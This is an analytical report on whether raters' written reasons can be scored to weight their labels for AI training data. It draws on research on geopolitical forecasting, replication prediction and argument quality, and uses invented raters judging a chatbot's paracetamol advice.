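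Some of these phrases may reveal the forecast instead of the quality of the reasoning. Several that were associated with good forecasters, such as "there are no" and "they won't", suggest that the writer expected the event not to happen. If most of the events didn't happen, as is usual in such tournaments, people who tended to say "no" would have been more accurate, and a model could have identified them from the answers these phrases reveal.

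Safety labels could cause the same problem. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are safe, a model could learn that "nothing wrong here" usually accompanies a correct label, and then give low scores to raters who report a danger, like Rater C. A developer can avoid this by comparing rationales only with others that defend the same label.

### Why hedging points both ways

The better forecasters on the site also hedged more, but Zong and colleagues found that financial analysts made fewer uncertain statements alongside their more accurate forecasts. They studied 16,044 notes by 19 analysts who were predicting companies' earnings per share, and compared each forecast with the same analyst's usual accuracy.

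Both findings can be true. Zong and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to be right when they feel certain, but that skilled people express more uncertainty in general. In the invented figures below, Rater C hedges much more often than Rater A and is more accurate overall, but both are less accurate when they hedge.

| Rater | Share of rationales that hedge | Accuracy when hedging | Accuracy when not hedging | Overall accuracy |
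|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50% | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| A | 10% | 50% | 70% | 68% |

Each rater's hedged labels are less accurate than that rater's other labels, but the combined totals mostly hide this. If the two raters label equally many items, their hedged labels are right 75% of the time and their other labels 77%, so a developer who looked only at these totals would think hedging hardly mattered. Giving every hedged label extra weight because good forecasters hedge would favour each rater's worse labels.

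The developer should instead give C more weight than A in general, but reduce each rater's weight on items where they hedge. The log-odds weights are 2.20 for C's confident labels and 1.39 for C's hedged ones, compared with 0.85 and 0 for A's, so C should outvote A even when C hedges and A is confident.

The evidence for Zong and colleagues' explanation is weak. Analysts who hedged more made smaller errors on average (a correlation of −0.24), but with 19 analysts, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in three. Analysts may also hedge more about companies whose earnings are hard to predict, which would make their hedged forecasts less accurate even if their feeling of certainty was uninformative. Still, the explanation fits the research on eyewitnesses, who were more often right when they used absolute language.

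So a feature that marks accurate people may not just fail to pick out their correct labels, but point to the wrong ones.

### Comparison classes and opposing views

A comparison class is a set of similar past cases that someone uses to estimate how often something happens. On the question of North Korea's missiles in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last known launch of a medium-range or longer missile was in 2017. Forecasters can use that date to estimate the chance of another launch. After at least 18 months without one, a launch in the next three months seems fairly unlikely. The method can mislead when the past cases aren't really alike.

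Rater C reasons similarly about the paracetamol answer. C doesn't know what is in this user's cold remedy, but places it in the class of cold and flu remedies, many of which contain paracetamol.

Karvetski and colleagues trained software to detect comparison classes using pairs of rationales from 100 questions. Both rationales in a pair answered the same question, but only one used a comparison class, so the software couldn't succeed just by learning which topics people tend to use comparison classes for. It relied on words such as "year", "last" and "average". Its scores correlated at 0.52 with one researcher's ratings of more than 300 other rationales, so it measures the use of comparison classes only roughly.

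The researchers then tested this score and AutoIC's complexity scores on 485 forecasters from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These workers probably resemble AI raters more than the volunteers in other tournaments do. They worked alone, though they could see each other's forecasts and rationales. The correlation with accuracy was 0.20 for dialectical complexity, 0.18 for comparison classes, 0.12 for word count and 0.11 for elaborative complexity. This fits the theory that weighing opposing views improves forecasts more than adding reasons for one view.

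Length explains most of the result for elaborative complexity, but not much of the results for dialectical complexity and comparison classes. The comparison-class scores correlate with word count as strongly as AutoIC's do. If each score's correlation with word count were exactly 0.70, then among people who write equally long rationales, the correlation with accuracy would be about 0.16 for dialectical complexity, 0.14 for comparison classes and 0.04 for elaborative complexity.

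Karvetski and colleagues found higher correlations in the Good Judgment Project, across 1,948 forecaster-years (one person's forecasts in one year). The correlation was 0.32 for comparison classes, 0.28 for dialectical complexity, and smaller for word count. However, the project had trained some forecasters to use comparison classes, put some in teams, and grouped the best performers together as superforecasters. People in these groups were more accurate and also wrote differently, which probably explains part of the higher correlations. A developer's raters usually all get the same instructions, so the lower correlations from Mechanical Turk are a better guide.

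In the project's fourth year, forecasters also ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. The ticked boxes correlated with accuracy at 0.15, and the software's scores at 0.33. This fits the evidence that people often describe their own reasoning poorly, although the software may also have had an advantage because its scores rise with the length of the written reasons. Either way, developers shouldn't expect much from asking raters to tick "I considered the other side".

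Several simpler features didn't replicate. Zong and colleagues found that good forecasters used more quotations, first-person pronouns and tentative words. On Mechanical Turk, quotations and first-person pronouns had no significant relationship with accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project, both were significantly related to accuracy, but tentative words were not. Training there made people more accurate and their writing less tentative. Focusing more on the past and less on the future correlated with accuracy in all three groups of forecasters. A developer who picked features from a single study could easily pick ones that don't work for their own raters.

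### Scoring with a language model

Language models pick up more from a rationale than word lists do. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes in plain English 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies, oversimplifying and relying on gut feeling. GPT-4o scored each rationale 0, 1 or 2 on every pattern. The researchers fitted a formula that combined these scores into one, and tested it on rationales they hadn't used for fitting.

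They scored 55,463 rationales from the Good Judgment Project. The table compares the results with those of older text-analysis methods, including the comparison-class and complexity scores from the earlier study.

| Correlation with accuracy | Language model's scores | Older methods |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Forecasters | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The figures for forecasters are higher because luck averages out over many questions. The scoring cost about $400, or less than a cent per rationale. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.54.

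Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the rationale gave specific facts and supported the probability. They tended to be less accurate when the forecaster was extremely confident, oversimplified the problem or mentioned only evidence for one outcome. Rater B lists only merits, so would probably get a low score for giving one-sided evidence.

The scores were much better at finding poor forecasts than excellent ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score and compared average accuracy, measured as the difference in Brier score between a forecast and the median of other recent forecasts. Accuracy improved by 0.09 between the lowest group and the third lowest. It improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Scores for whole forecasters showed a similar pattern, though accuracy rose somewhat more towards the top.

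GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of these questions, since it extended to 2023 and the tournament ended in 2015. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the same formula, without refitting it, to forecasts of events in 2025. The questions and forecasters were new, and people gave ranges of values instead of probabilities. The correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, nearly as high as before. This result is probably the strongest evidence for the second premise, because the training data couldn't have included the outcomes.

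However, GPT-4o saw each forecast as well as its rationale, so the result isn't evidence about the reasons alone. Extreme forecasts are penalized heavily when they are wrong, so part of the score may reflect the forecast itself. A label of "safe" or "unsafe" gives a scorer much less information than a forecast does.

### Reasons that readers like

Forecasting research suggests that people would often choose badly if a developer asked them which rationales seem most convincing. In *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (2017), Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues studied forecasters who read anonymous rationales from a parallel group, rated how useful they were, and could then revise their own forecasts.

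Longer rationales tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.59), and readers were more likely to revise their forecasts after reading a highly rated rationale (0.45). But whether those revisions improved accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the rationale's rating (0.01) or its length (0.02).

The researchers also trained a model on the words and grammar of the rationales. Its predictions correlated with improvement at 0.21, so the text contained useful information that the ratings missed. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the researchers tested it only on rationales that had led to more than three revisions, where luck matters less.

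Readers gave higher ratings to rationales with news links, numbers and quotations. The rationales that improved forecasts had more conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas", which often connect competing points. They also had more words such as "no" and "unlikely", which again raises the suspicion that they helped simply by telling people that nothing would happen.

Schwartz and colleagues measured whether a rationale helped its readers, not whether its writer was accurate. Karvetski and colleagues tested the writers' accuracy in a 2026 study of 5,190 rationales with similar ratings. For single forecasts, the correlation with accuracy was 0.07 for human ratings and 0.23 for GPT-4o's scores. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human raters saw only the text while GPT-4o also saw the forecast. For individual forecasters, the correlations were closer, at 0.40 for human ratings and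 0.50 for GPT-4o's scores.

People did better with the 2025 questions. Their ratings of a rationale's helpfulness correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly above the model's 0.16, although the model's ratings were still more closely related to the accuracy of forecasters (0.46 compared with 0.33). So human readers aren't always poor judges of reasons, but their ratings were again strongly related to length, with a correlation of about 0.5.

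Human raters also agreed with each other less than the language models did. In the Good Judgment Project, pairs of raters had an average kappa of 0.24 on their five-point scale, while GPT-4o and Gemini had 0.59 when they scored the 60 patterns. The raters had the harder task of judging overall usefulness, which may explain part of the gap. That would be a reason to ask scorers about specific features of a rationale instead of its general quality.

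### Do better scores make better pools?

Other signals also predict who will forecast well. Karvetski and colleagues used one season's data to predict forecasters' accuracy in the next. The average correlation was 0.70 for past accuracy, 0.57 for how much people changed their forecasts at each update, 0.55 for the language model's scores and 0.30 for word count. The accuracy measure also gave credit for answering more questions, which may have raised all four correlations.

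For single forecasts, the language model's scores did best, at 0.16, narrowly ahead of past accuracy at 0.13. These comparisons test each signal separately, so they don't show how much rationales would add for a developer who already knows each rater's record.

Shinitzky, Shemesh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving geopolitical forecasts with 100 brains and one computer*, used a model to predict which of 1,530 forecasts were correct from many signals, including the wording of the rationales, the forecasters' psychological traits and ratings from other people. They report excellent accuracy on held-out data. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, reports that the most important features were how extreme a forecast was and how far it lay from the group's average, followed by the wording of the rationale. That ranking doesn't show how much accuracy would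 fall without the text.

The forecasts also came from 153 people answering ten questions. If forecasts on the same question appeared in both the training and test data, the model could have learned how that question turned out and which arguments happened to support the right answer. Its accuracy would be convincing evidence of how well it would do on new questions only if the researchers had held out entire questions, and even then ten questions would be very few.

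Karvetski and colleagues tested more directly whether rationale scores improve pooled forecasts. They started with the first 30 forecasts on each question, kept the 10 or 20 ranked highest on a given measure, and took their mean or median. The pooled forecasts improved most clearly when forecasters were chosen by their past accuracy or average rationale score. Choosing each forecast by the score of its own rationale helped little, especially with the median, even though this score was the best predictor of a single forecast's accuracy.

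The likely explanation is that the score mainly identifies bad forecasts, which have little effect on the median anyway. Suppose five people give an event chances of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 90%, and the event doesn't happen. Removing the 90% forecast lowers the mean from 32% to 17.5%, but the median only from 20% to 17.5%.

This matters for labels because a majority vote is a median. If "safe" counts as 0 and "unsafe" as 1, the median of an odd number of labels is the majority's choice. Removing a few bad labels from a large pool may therefore change little. Removing them could matter more with three raters, where one careless label often decides the result. It could also matter when a developer trains a reward model on every label separately, since each bad label then has some effect.

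Scores for people look more promising, but in small pools they have the same limit as track records. Even if the correlation in the earlier example were 0.51, two low scorers would still outvote one high scorer. The weights would help only when two raters disagree, in which case the high scorer would be right 60% of the time.

Combined forecasts can also be very accurate without using written reasons. In Martin's analysis of 694,442 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, an average weighted by past accuracy and frequency of updating scored 0.985, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models that added further predictors did worse. Forecasts made shortly before the answer became clear probably raised the score, but it still leaves little room for rationales to improve accuracy. Rationales would be most useful where nobody has a track record, which is often true of raters.

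### From forecasts to labels

Some of this evidence should carry over to labels. The rationales that GPT-4o scored had a median length of 35 words, within the 10 to 50 words that the HelpSteer3 project asked for, so short texts can contain a usable signal. Oversimplifying and ignoring contrary evidence seem likely to cause mistakes in labels as well as forecasts. A tool that mainly finds weak work could help a developer decide which labels to check.

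But the researchers scored only some of what forecasters wrote. Of the 424,764 rationales in the tournament's records, about 175,000 were one of ten stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast". The researchers excluded these and everything else under ten words. Writing a rationale was also optional. Paid raters who must write one for every item may produce a lot of filler just long enough to meet a minimum length, and a developer still has to give some weight to the labels that come with it.

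Part of the signal may also disappear when raters give labels instead of probabilities. Extreme confidence was one of the strongest signs of an inaccurate forecast, but overconfidence alone doesn't make a "safe" or "unsafe" label wrong. For labels, the relevant features are those associated with choosing the wrong side, and these studies don't separate them from features associated with choosing too extreme a number.

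The largest obstacle is that the researchers needed outcomes to weight each of the 60 patterns. A developer would have to use gold labels instead, as with the eyewitness classifier, or borrow the formula from forecasting. The formula transferred to new forecasting questions, but Karvetski and colleagues say that its use in other fields remains an open question. Patterns such as paying attention to deadlines are useful for forecasts but mostly irrelevant to whether a chatbot's answer is safe.

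A language model that scores labels may also have the answer from its training data, whereas GPT-4o's training data couldn't cover the events of 2025. Like a human scorer who knows about cold remedies, the model might then give C a high score just for being right. The developer could get the same benefit more simply by asking the model whether the chatbot's answer is safe. To find out whether raters' reasons add anything, the developer would have to compare the weighted labels with the model's own.

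## A trial of weighting by number of reasons: predicting replications

Fitting a scoring formula like the one Karvetski and colleagues used requires known answers. A developer without them could apply a simpler rule, such as counting the different reasons a person gives. The repliCATS (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science) research project built weights of this kind and scored the results.

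Its participants predicted whether published findings in the social sciences would replicate, that is, whether a new study of the same question would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Replication is hard to predict. SCORE, the research programme that included repliCATS, tried to replicate findings from 164 papers and succeeded with 49%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

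### Estimating, discussing and counting reasons

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-day workshop in the Netherlands in 2019. The 25 participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, judged 25 findings that other teams had already tried to replicate.

Participants worked in groups of five. For each finding, they spent about 15 minutes reading a summary and the paper, then privately estimated the probability that it would replicate, with a lower and an upper bound, and typed their reasons. Next they saw the group's anonymous estimates and reasons and discussed them face to face for about another 15 minutes. Finally, each person gave a second private estimate. They didn't have to agree, because the researchers pooled the second estimates mathematically. The discussion made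 20 of the 25 participants more accurate and lowered the average Brier score by 0.03.

Three analysts then sorted the comments using a list of 24 codes, most of them types of reason, such as sample size, plausibility and reputation. They coded everything, met to discuss their differences, waited at least two weeks and coded it all again independently. A person's "breadth of reasoning" on a finding was the number of different codes in their comments, excluding codes the analysts had applied too inconsistently. One participant wrote only that the claim seemed intuitive, and that comment received one code. Another participant's comment received four codes because it asked how the researchers had measured competition, called the effect plausible, and doubted that results from undergraduates would hold for other people.

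The analysts coded reasons without judging how good they were or which side they supported. One participant trusted a finding because the effect was so strong, while another distrusted a finding because its effect was too large to believe. The analysts gave both comments the code for effect size. A count like this would again favour Rater B's list of merits over Rater C's one decisive reason on the paracetamol answer.

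### Two ways to turn reasons into weights

Write $B_{i,c}$ for participant $i$'s second estimate on finding $c$, and $w_{i,c}$ for the weight it gets. The pooled probability is the weighted average:

$$\hat{p}_c = \frac{\sum_i w_{i,c}\,B_{i,c}}{\sum_i w_{i,c}}$$

*ReasoningWAgg*, a page in the manual for the project's software, gives two rules for the weights. Under the simpler rule, $w_{i,c}$ is the number of distinct reasons that the person gave for that finding. The other rule gives more credit for reasons that the person seldom uses:

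$$w_{i,c} = \sum_r x_{i,c,r}\,(1 - f_{i,r})$$

Here $x_{i,c,r}$ is 1 if the person used reason $r$ on this finding and 0 otherwise, and $f_{i,r}$ is the share of all their findings on which they used it. If nobody gives a reason, the software uses an unweighted average.

Suppose a study of 40 students finds that people at a tidy desk give more to charity. Three invented participants estimate the chance that this finding will replicate. Each has judged ten findings, including this one. The numbers in brackets show how many of the ten findings they used each reason for.

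| Participant | Estimate | Reasons | Weight by number | Weight favouring rare reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 70% | Plausible (5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Eli | 20% | Small sample (10), field with a poor record (8), weak statistical result (9) | 3 | 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Farah | 60% | Large effect (4), materials available online (1) | 2 | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 |

The simple average is 50%. Weighting by number of reasons gives (70 + 3 × 20 + 2 × 60) / 6, or about 42%, because Eli's forecast gets the most weight. The rule that favours rare reasons gives 57%, because Eli's reasons are his usual ones and get almost no weight. If the finding fails to replicate, the Brier scores are 0.25 for the simple average, 0.17 for weighting by number and 0.32 for favouring rare reasons.

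That last rule is meant to reward people who respond to the particular finding instead of repeating a stock phrase. But it also penalises good habits, because someone who checks the sample size every time gets no credit for it, even when the sample size is what is wrong with the study. Wintle and colleagues found that the more accurate participants mentioned effect size and reputation more often than the others, so repeating a reason may well be a sign of skill.

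### More accurate people, but no better pool

Participants who gave more kinds of reasons tended to be more accurate. This breadth explained 17% of the variation in their Brier scores before the discussion and 15% after it, which corresponds to correlations with accuracy of about 0.41 and 0.39. With only 25 participants, the true correlation before the discussion could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.69, and Wintle and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis.

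Hanea and colleagues used the same workshop data to compare 21 ways of pooling the estimates. The reason weights had an advantage, because a preliminary analysis of these data had already shown that people who gave more reasons were more accurate. Yet both versions of the weights had poor Brier scores compared with the other methods and were mediocre on the other measures.

*Introducing {aggreCAT}* (Wilkinson and Gould, 2026) gives exact figures for four of the methods. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a finding that replicated gets a higher pooled probability than one that didn't.

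| Weights | Brier score | AUC | Findings on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.152 | 0.936 | 84% |
| Number of reasons | 0.154 | 0.891 | 84% |
| Score on a statistics and research quiz | 0.148 | 0.942 | 84% |
| Narrowness of the person's range | 0.137 | 0.929 | 84% |

Reason weights therefore did about as well as equal weights on the Brier score. The gap in AUC looks larger, but it amounts to a difference of seven pairs of findings. Pairing each of the 13 findings that replicated with each of the 12 that didn't gives 156 pairs, of which equal weights ordered 146 correctly and reason weights 139. A single finding that moved several places in the ranking could account for the difference.

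The last column matters most for labels. All four methods would have got 21 of the 25 findings right if the researchers had needed only a yes or no on each. This fits the earlier calculation that weak signals rarely change a vote.

The figures are also relevant to the fourth premise, that rationales add to signals that are easier to collect. The best of the four methods gave more weight to people whose lower and upper bounds were closer together, which is a form of stated confidence and needs no analysts. In the pool, quiz scores also did slightly better than reasons, and their correlation with individual accuracy after the discussion was 0.46.

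### Why both results can hold

The correlation of 0.39 between number of reasons and accuracy is too weak for weighting to change the pooled predictions much. After the discussion, individual Brier scores ranged from 0.123 to 0.236, which for 25 people suggests a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the standard deviation of the number of reasons is half its mean, weighting by it improves the average individual Brier score by about 0.39 × 0.03 × 0.5, or 0.006.

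Chance could easily hide an improvement of that size. If the weights move the pooled forecast by five percentage points on a typical finding, and are as likely to move it the wrong way as the right way, chance alone will change the average Brier score over 25 findings by about 0.008 in either direction. So the correlation in favor of reason weights and the poor result against them are both weak evidence.

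The two analyses also measure different things. Wintle and colleagues compared people by their average number of reasons, while the weights depend on how many reasons a person gave for each finding. People may write most about the findings that puzzle them. If so, the weights would favour each person's least reliable estimates, even if people who write more are better forecasters overall. Hedging caused a similar problem in the forecasting research.

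The discussion probably weakened the weights further. Suppose Eli tells his group about the small sample, and Dana lowers her estimate but types nothing new. Her second estimate reflects his reason, but her weight doesn't.

Many comments were also missing or very short. Participants left about half of the optional text boxes blank. On the main question, they gave a written answer 84% of the time in the first round and either 52% or 60% in the second (the paper's count and percentage don't match). Half of these answers had 22 words or fewer. Hanea and colleagues doubt that participants typed up their reasons diligently after just talking through a finding, and Wintle and colleagues note that some accurate participants wrote very little.

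Weighting by number of reasons also makes the pooled prediction noisier when some participants give more reasons than others. Suppose five of the 25 participants give no reasons, ten give one and ten give three. If their errors are independent, the weighted average reduces them only as much as an equal average of 16 people would. The weights improve on an equal average of all 25 only if they more than make up for this loss.

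Some participants may have known the answers. The organisers removed ten findings that had been in the news and asked anyone who knew a finding's outcome to stay out of the discussion of it. Even so, Wilkinson and Gould think many participants were familiar with some of the results, since the set included some infamous replications. Someone who remembers that a finding failed to replicate needs only one reason, so counting reasons would give little weight to an almost certainly correct estimate.

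### Why a bolder average did better

One of the most accurate methods ignored reasons altogether. It took the simple average and pushed it towards 0 or 100%, which is called extremising. The formula that Hanea and colleagues used turns 60% into 77%, 70% into 94% and 30% into 6%, and leaves 50% where it is. (It gives the same numbers as the chance that most of 13 independent voters are right when each is right 60%, 70% or 30% of the time.)

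Averaged estimates tend to be too cautious. If five people each know a different good reason to doubt a finding, each might put its chance of replicating at 35%. Someone who knew all five reasons would give a much lower estimate, but the average stays at 35%. Weighting by number of reasons can't fix this, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates.

Extremising improves the Brier score only when the average is usually on the right side of 50%. Moving a forecast from 70% to 94% helps if such findings replicate more than 82% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. In the workshop, the average was on the right side for 84% of findings. Hanea and colleagues also chose how far to move the forecasts by checking what worked best on these same outcomes, which a developer without known answers can't do. Extremising also did well on two sets of geopolitical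 forecasts, again with settings tuned to the outcomes. It wouldn't change a yes-or-no label, because it never moves a forecast across 50%.

### Larger studies since then

Later groups predicted less accurately. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), 88 beginners and 98 more experienced people followed a similar procedure, and the researchers checked their predictions against 29 new replications. The experienced participants had more training and did better on a quiz about statistics and research, but they didn't predict better. Their estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 61% of findings, compared with 69% for the beginners. On a measure of how close the estimates were to the outcomes, the two groups scored 0.57 and 0.58, a difference that could easily be chance. Since 19 of the 29 findings replicated, someone who predicted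 that every finding would replicate would have been right 66% of the time.

Weights chosen from a small study may not improve accuracy in another group. Quiz scores correlated with accuracy among the 25 workshop participants, but here the group that knew more statistics was no more accurate. Experienced people can presumably list more reasons for and against a finding. If so, weighting by number of reasons would have given them more influence without making the pool more accurate.

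The main repliCATS study covered 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) compared the study's forecasts with 37 high-powered replications. The median AUC was 0.76 (range 0.68 to 0.81), and the forecasts were on the right side of 50% for a median of 68% of findings. A rival project that used prediction markets, in which people trade bets on the outcome, had the same median AUC and was on the right side for 73%. Both projects did much worse than the workshop, which had an AUC of 0.94 and was on the right side for 84%. If the 70% forecasts in the main study came true about 68% of the time, the workshop's extremising formula would have made them worse.

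These headline results don't include a separate score for reason weights. Coding the comments by hand was also a large job. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS process*, report that five analysts coded the comments for only 776 of the 3,000 findings (13,901 of 46,408 justifications). Reason weights might have had more effect in this study than in the workshop because the pools were smaller, with 4 to 15 people per finding according to Gould, Gray and colleagues in *aggreCAT*.

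Researchers now have the estimates and reasons needed for a better test, but too few replication outcomes. The dataset *repliCATS-SCORE* (2026) contains individual estimates from both rounds, free-text reasons and the results of 38 pooling methods for 4,000 findings, plus the original 25. A language model could code all 46,408 justifications for about $335, at the price Karvetski and colleagues paid to score forecasters' rationales. However, 37 replications are hardly more than the workshop's 25. Even with the 164 papers in the wider programme, an improvement of 0.006 in the Brier score would be hard to distinguish from luck.

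## Scoring the quality of an argument

Counting reasons gives a decisive reason and a pointless one the same credit. Computer scientists have tried to do better by building software that identifies the arguments in a text and judges their quality. Their work is directly relevant to the third premise, that people or software can score rationales reliably. But scorers could agree perfectly and still be scoring something unrelated to accuracy, so a developer needs to check both whether scorers agree and whether their scores are related to accuracy.

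### From text to argument

Argument mining is the automatic extraction of arguments from text. Software first finds the passages that argue for something and sorts them into premises (the reasons) and conclusions. It then works out which premises support or attack which conclusions. Finally, it or another program scores the arguments. Each task needs its own training data. *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* (2022) uses one dataset of over 25,000 texts marked as arguments or not, another of nearly 30,000 Wikipedia sentences scored for how likely they are to be evidence, and a third of arguments scored from weak to strong.

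In the paracetamol example, Rater C's conclusion is the label, "unsafe". Three premises together support the intermediate conclusion that the person could take double the dose: the person takes a cold remedy, many such remedies contain paracetamol, and the answer doesn't say to check the packet. This intermediate conclusion supports "unsafe" when combined with a premise C leaves out, that a double dose can do harm. C's opening remark, that the dose is right for someone taking only paracetamol, counts against the conclusion. Rater B gives separate premises that each support "safe", and none of them concerns the cold remedy. Rater A's rationale doesn't contain a complete sentence, so software may not recognise it as an argument.

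Language models can skip the first two steps and score a text directly.

### Three kinds of quality

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, drew on theories going back to Aristotle to define 15 dimensions of argument quality. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls theirs the most commonly adopted scheme. Apart from overall quality, it has three main dimensions, which cover the other eleven:

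- Logical quality is how well the premises justify the conclusion. They should be worth believing, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it.
- Rhetorical quality is how well the text persuades its audience. It depends on credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, an appropriate style and a sensible order.
- Dialectical quality is how far the text helps to settle the disagreement in a way its audience can accept. It should be relevant to the issue and answer the objections that the writer could foresee.

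B is clear and well ordered, but its premises aren't sufficient, because they could all be true while the person takes a double dose. C does better on logical quality, and also on dialectical quality because it addresses the obvious objection that the dose is correct.

Three experts scored 304 arguments from debate websites from 1 to 3 on every dimension. Agreement was moderate at best. Even the two experts who agreed most had an alpha of only 0.51 for overall quality and 0.26 for emotional appeal. Only one argument got a majority score of 3 for answering objections, since few arguments answered any.

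The experts also barely separated logic from persuasion, as their scores for the two correlated at 0.81. Wachsmuth and colleagues think this fits the theory, because good logic is one way to persuade people. Another explanation is that scorers who like a text score it higher on everything. Either way, a developer who asks scorers to rate logic may mostly get ratings of persuasiveness.

### Well argued and wrong

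A score might measure whether the conclusion follows from the premises (validity), whether the text persuades people, whether it is about the item, or whether its premises are true. Two more invented raters show how these come apart on the paracetamol answer:

- Rater D, safe: "Doubling up would be dangerous, but cold remedies contain decongestants, not painkillers. So the only paracetamol this person takes is the dose given here, which is within the limit."
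- Rater E, unsafe: "Chatbots shouldn't talk about medicine. My cousin took some pills he read about online and ended up in hospital."

| Rater | Right label? | Valid? | Persuasive? | About this item? | True premises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | No | No | Fairly | Mostly | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | Yes | No | To some people | Barely | Hard to say |

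D is well argued but wrong, and E is badly argued but right. D even raises the same danger as C and gives a reason to dismiss it. That reason is false, but a scorer who knows nothing about cold remedies can't tell whether to believe C or D.

Wachsmuth and colleagues' scheme doesn't help with this, because it scores premises on acceptability instead of truth. A premise is acceptable if the audience could rationally believe it, and many sensible people would believe D. To rank C above D, a scorer has to look up what cold remedies contain, which amounts to labelling the answer again.

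### How well people agree

In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) had crowd workers compare 16,927 pairs of arguments from debate websites, with both arguments in a pair taking the same side. Five workers judged each pair and wrote a short reason for their choice. The researchers told them not to judge whether the arguments were true, so the results can't show whether convincing arguments are accurate.

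The researchers also read the workers' reasons, and rejected 1,161 of about 85,000 judgments because the people who made them had pasted the same reason repeatedly, merely rephrased the arguments, written nonsense or joined in the debate. Like Meta's audit of written explanations, this check can catch bad work but doesn't grade the rest.

In a pilot, a worker with a good record matched the pooled verdict on 93.5% of pairs. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best-ranked of the workers who had judged each pair and included that worker's own vote in the pool. Their software matched the verdict on 76 to 78% of pairs when tested on new topics.

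People agree much less when they score one argument at a time. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019), ten crowd workers read each of 30,497 arguments and said whether they would recommend it to a friend for a speech, whatever their own opinion. The arguments had to be between 35 and 210 characters long, which made them about as short as raters' rationales. The workers' average kappa for quality was only 0.12. They had a kappa of 0.83 on which side each argument took, so they were reading carefully but had different ideas about quality.

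Averaging several workers' verdicts gives a more reliable score than using one. When Gretz and colleagues randomly split the ten workers into two groups of five, the groups' scores correlated at 0.42. This implies that the average of all ten correlates at about 0.77 with the score that a very large crowd would give, while one worker's verdict correlates at about 0.36. If the large crowd's score correlated at 0.2 with whether a label is right, the correlation would be just 0.07 for one worker's verdict and 0.15 for the average of ten. A developer who can afford ten people to score a rationale could ask them to label the chatbot's answer instead.

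An argument's length correlated at 0.21 with the pooled scores, and the best software's scores correlated at 0.52. Again, nobody checked the scores against the truth, which would be hard for topics such as whether to abolish capital punishment.

### Scores checked against correct answers

In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) tested whether scorers prefer the rationales behind more accurate answers. Teams of 5 to 21 people wrote 279 rationales for their answers to 17 problems, such as logic puzzles, finding where someone took a photo, and estimating the number of sweets in a jar. Scorers saw a problem and two teams' rationales, and chose the better justified one. When one team's answer was more accurate, 218 crowd workers chose that team's rationale 62.2% of the time. Six people with postgraduate training in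 logic or the psychology of reasoning, who judged nine of the problems, chose it 74.4% of the time.

Pairs of crowd workers made the same choice 71% of the time and pairs of experts 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. So forced choices between rationales for the same item look reliable enough for the third premise, at least with expert scorers. They are also quick, taking a median of 9 seconds for crowd workers and 14 for experts, although scorers had usually read the texts before.

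Much of this success may come from scorers recognising the right answer, because they saw the answers with the rationales. Crowd workers picked the more accurate rationale 98% of the time on a visual puzzle that nearly every team solved, but 55% of the time or less on six of the 17 problems. Experts did so only 44% of the time on the hardest problem. It described two groups of 100 people, with flying licences held by 20% of Group A and 60% of Group B, and asked for the chance that a person without a licence belonged to Group A. The answer is 67%, because 80 of the 120 people without a licence are in Group A. One team explained this in a few lines. Another worked through Bayes' theorem at length but calculated the chance for a person with a licence, and got 25%.

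The problem that asked teams to identify the source of a document doesn't fit this explanation. Few teams could do it, yet crowd workers favoured the more accurate rationale 74% of the time, perhaps because a team that had found the source could say where. Still, a comparison with forecasting gives the explanation some support. The correlation between how often crowd workers chose a rationale and its accuracy was 0.34, compared with 0.07 and 0.19 for people's ratings of single forecasts, where readers couldn't know the answer.

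The experts' choices did better than word count, at 0.41 compared with 0.27. But team size, which can be counted without reading anything, reached 0.35.

For labels, comparing reasons matters when two raters disagree. In the earlier invented example, a third rater of average accuracy picked the right label 70% of the time. Crowd workers comparing the two raters' reasons would do worse than that if they performed as they did here. Experts would do slightly better, but they could label the answer themselves, using the reasons as evidence.

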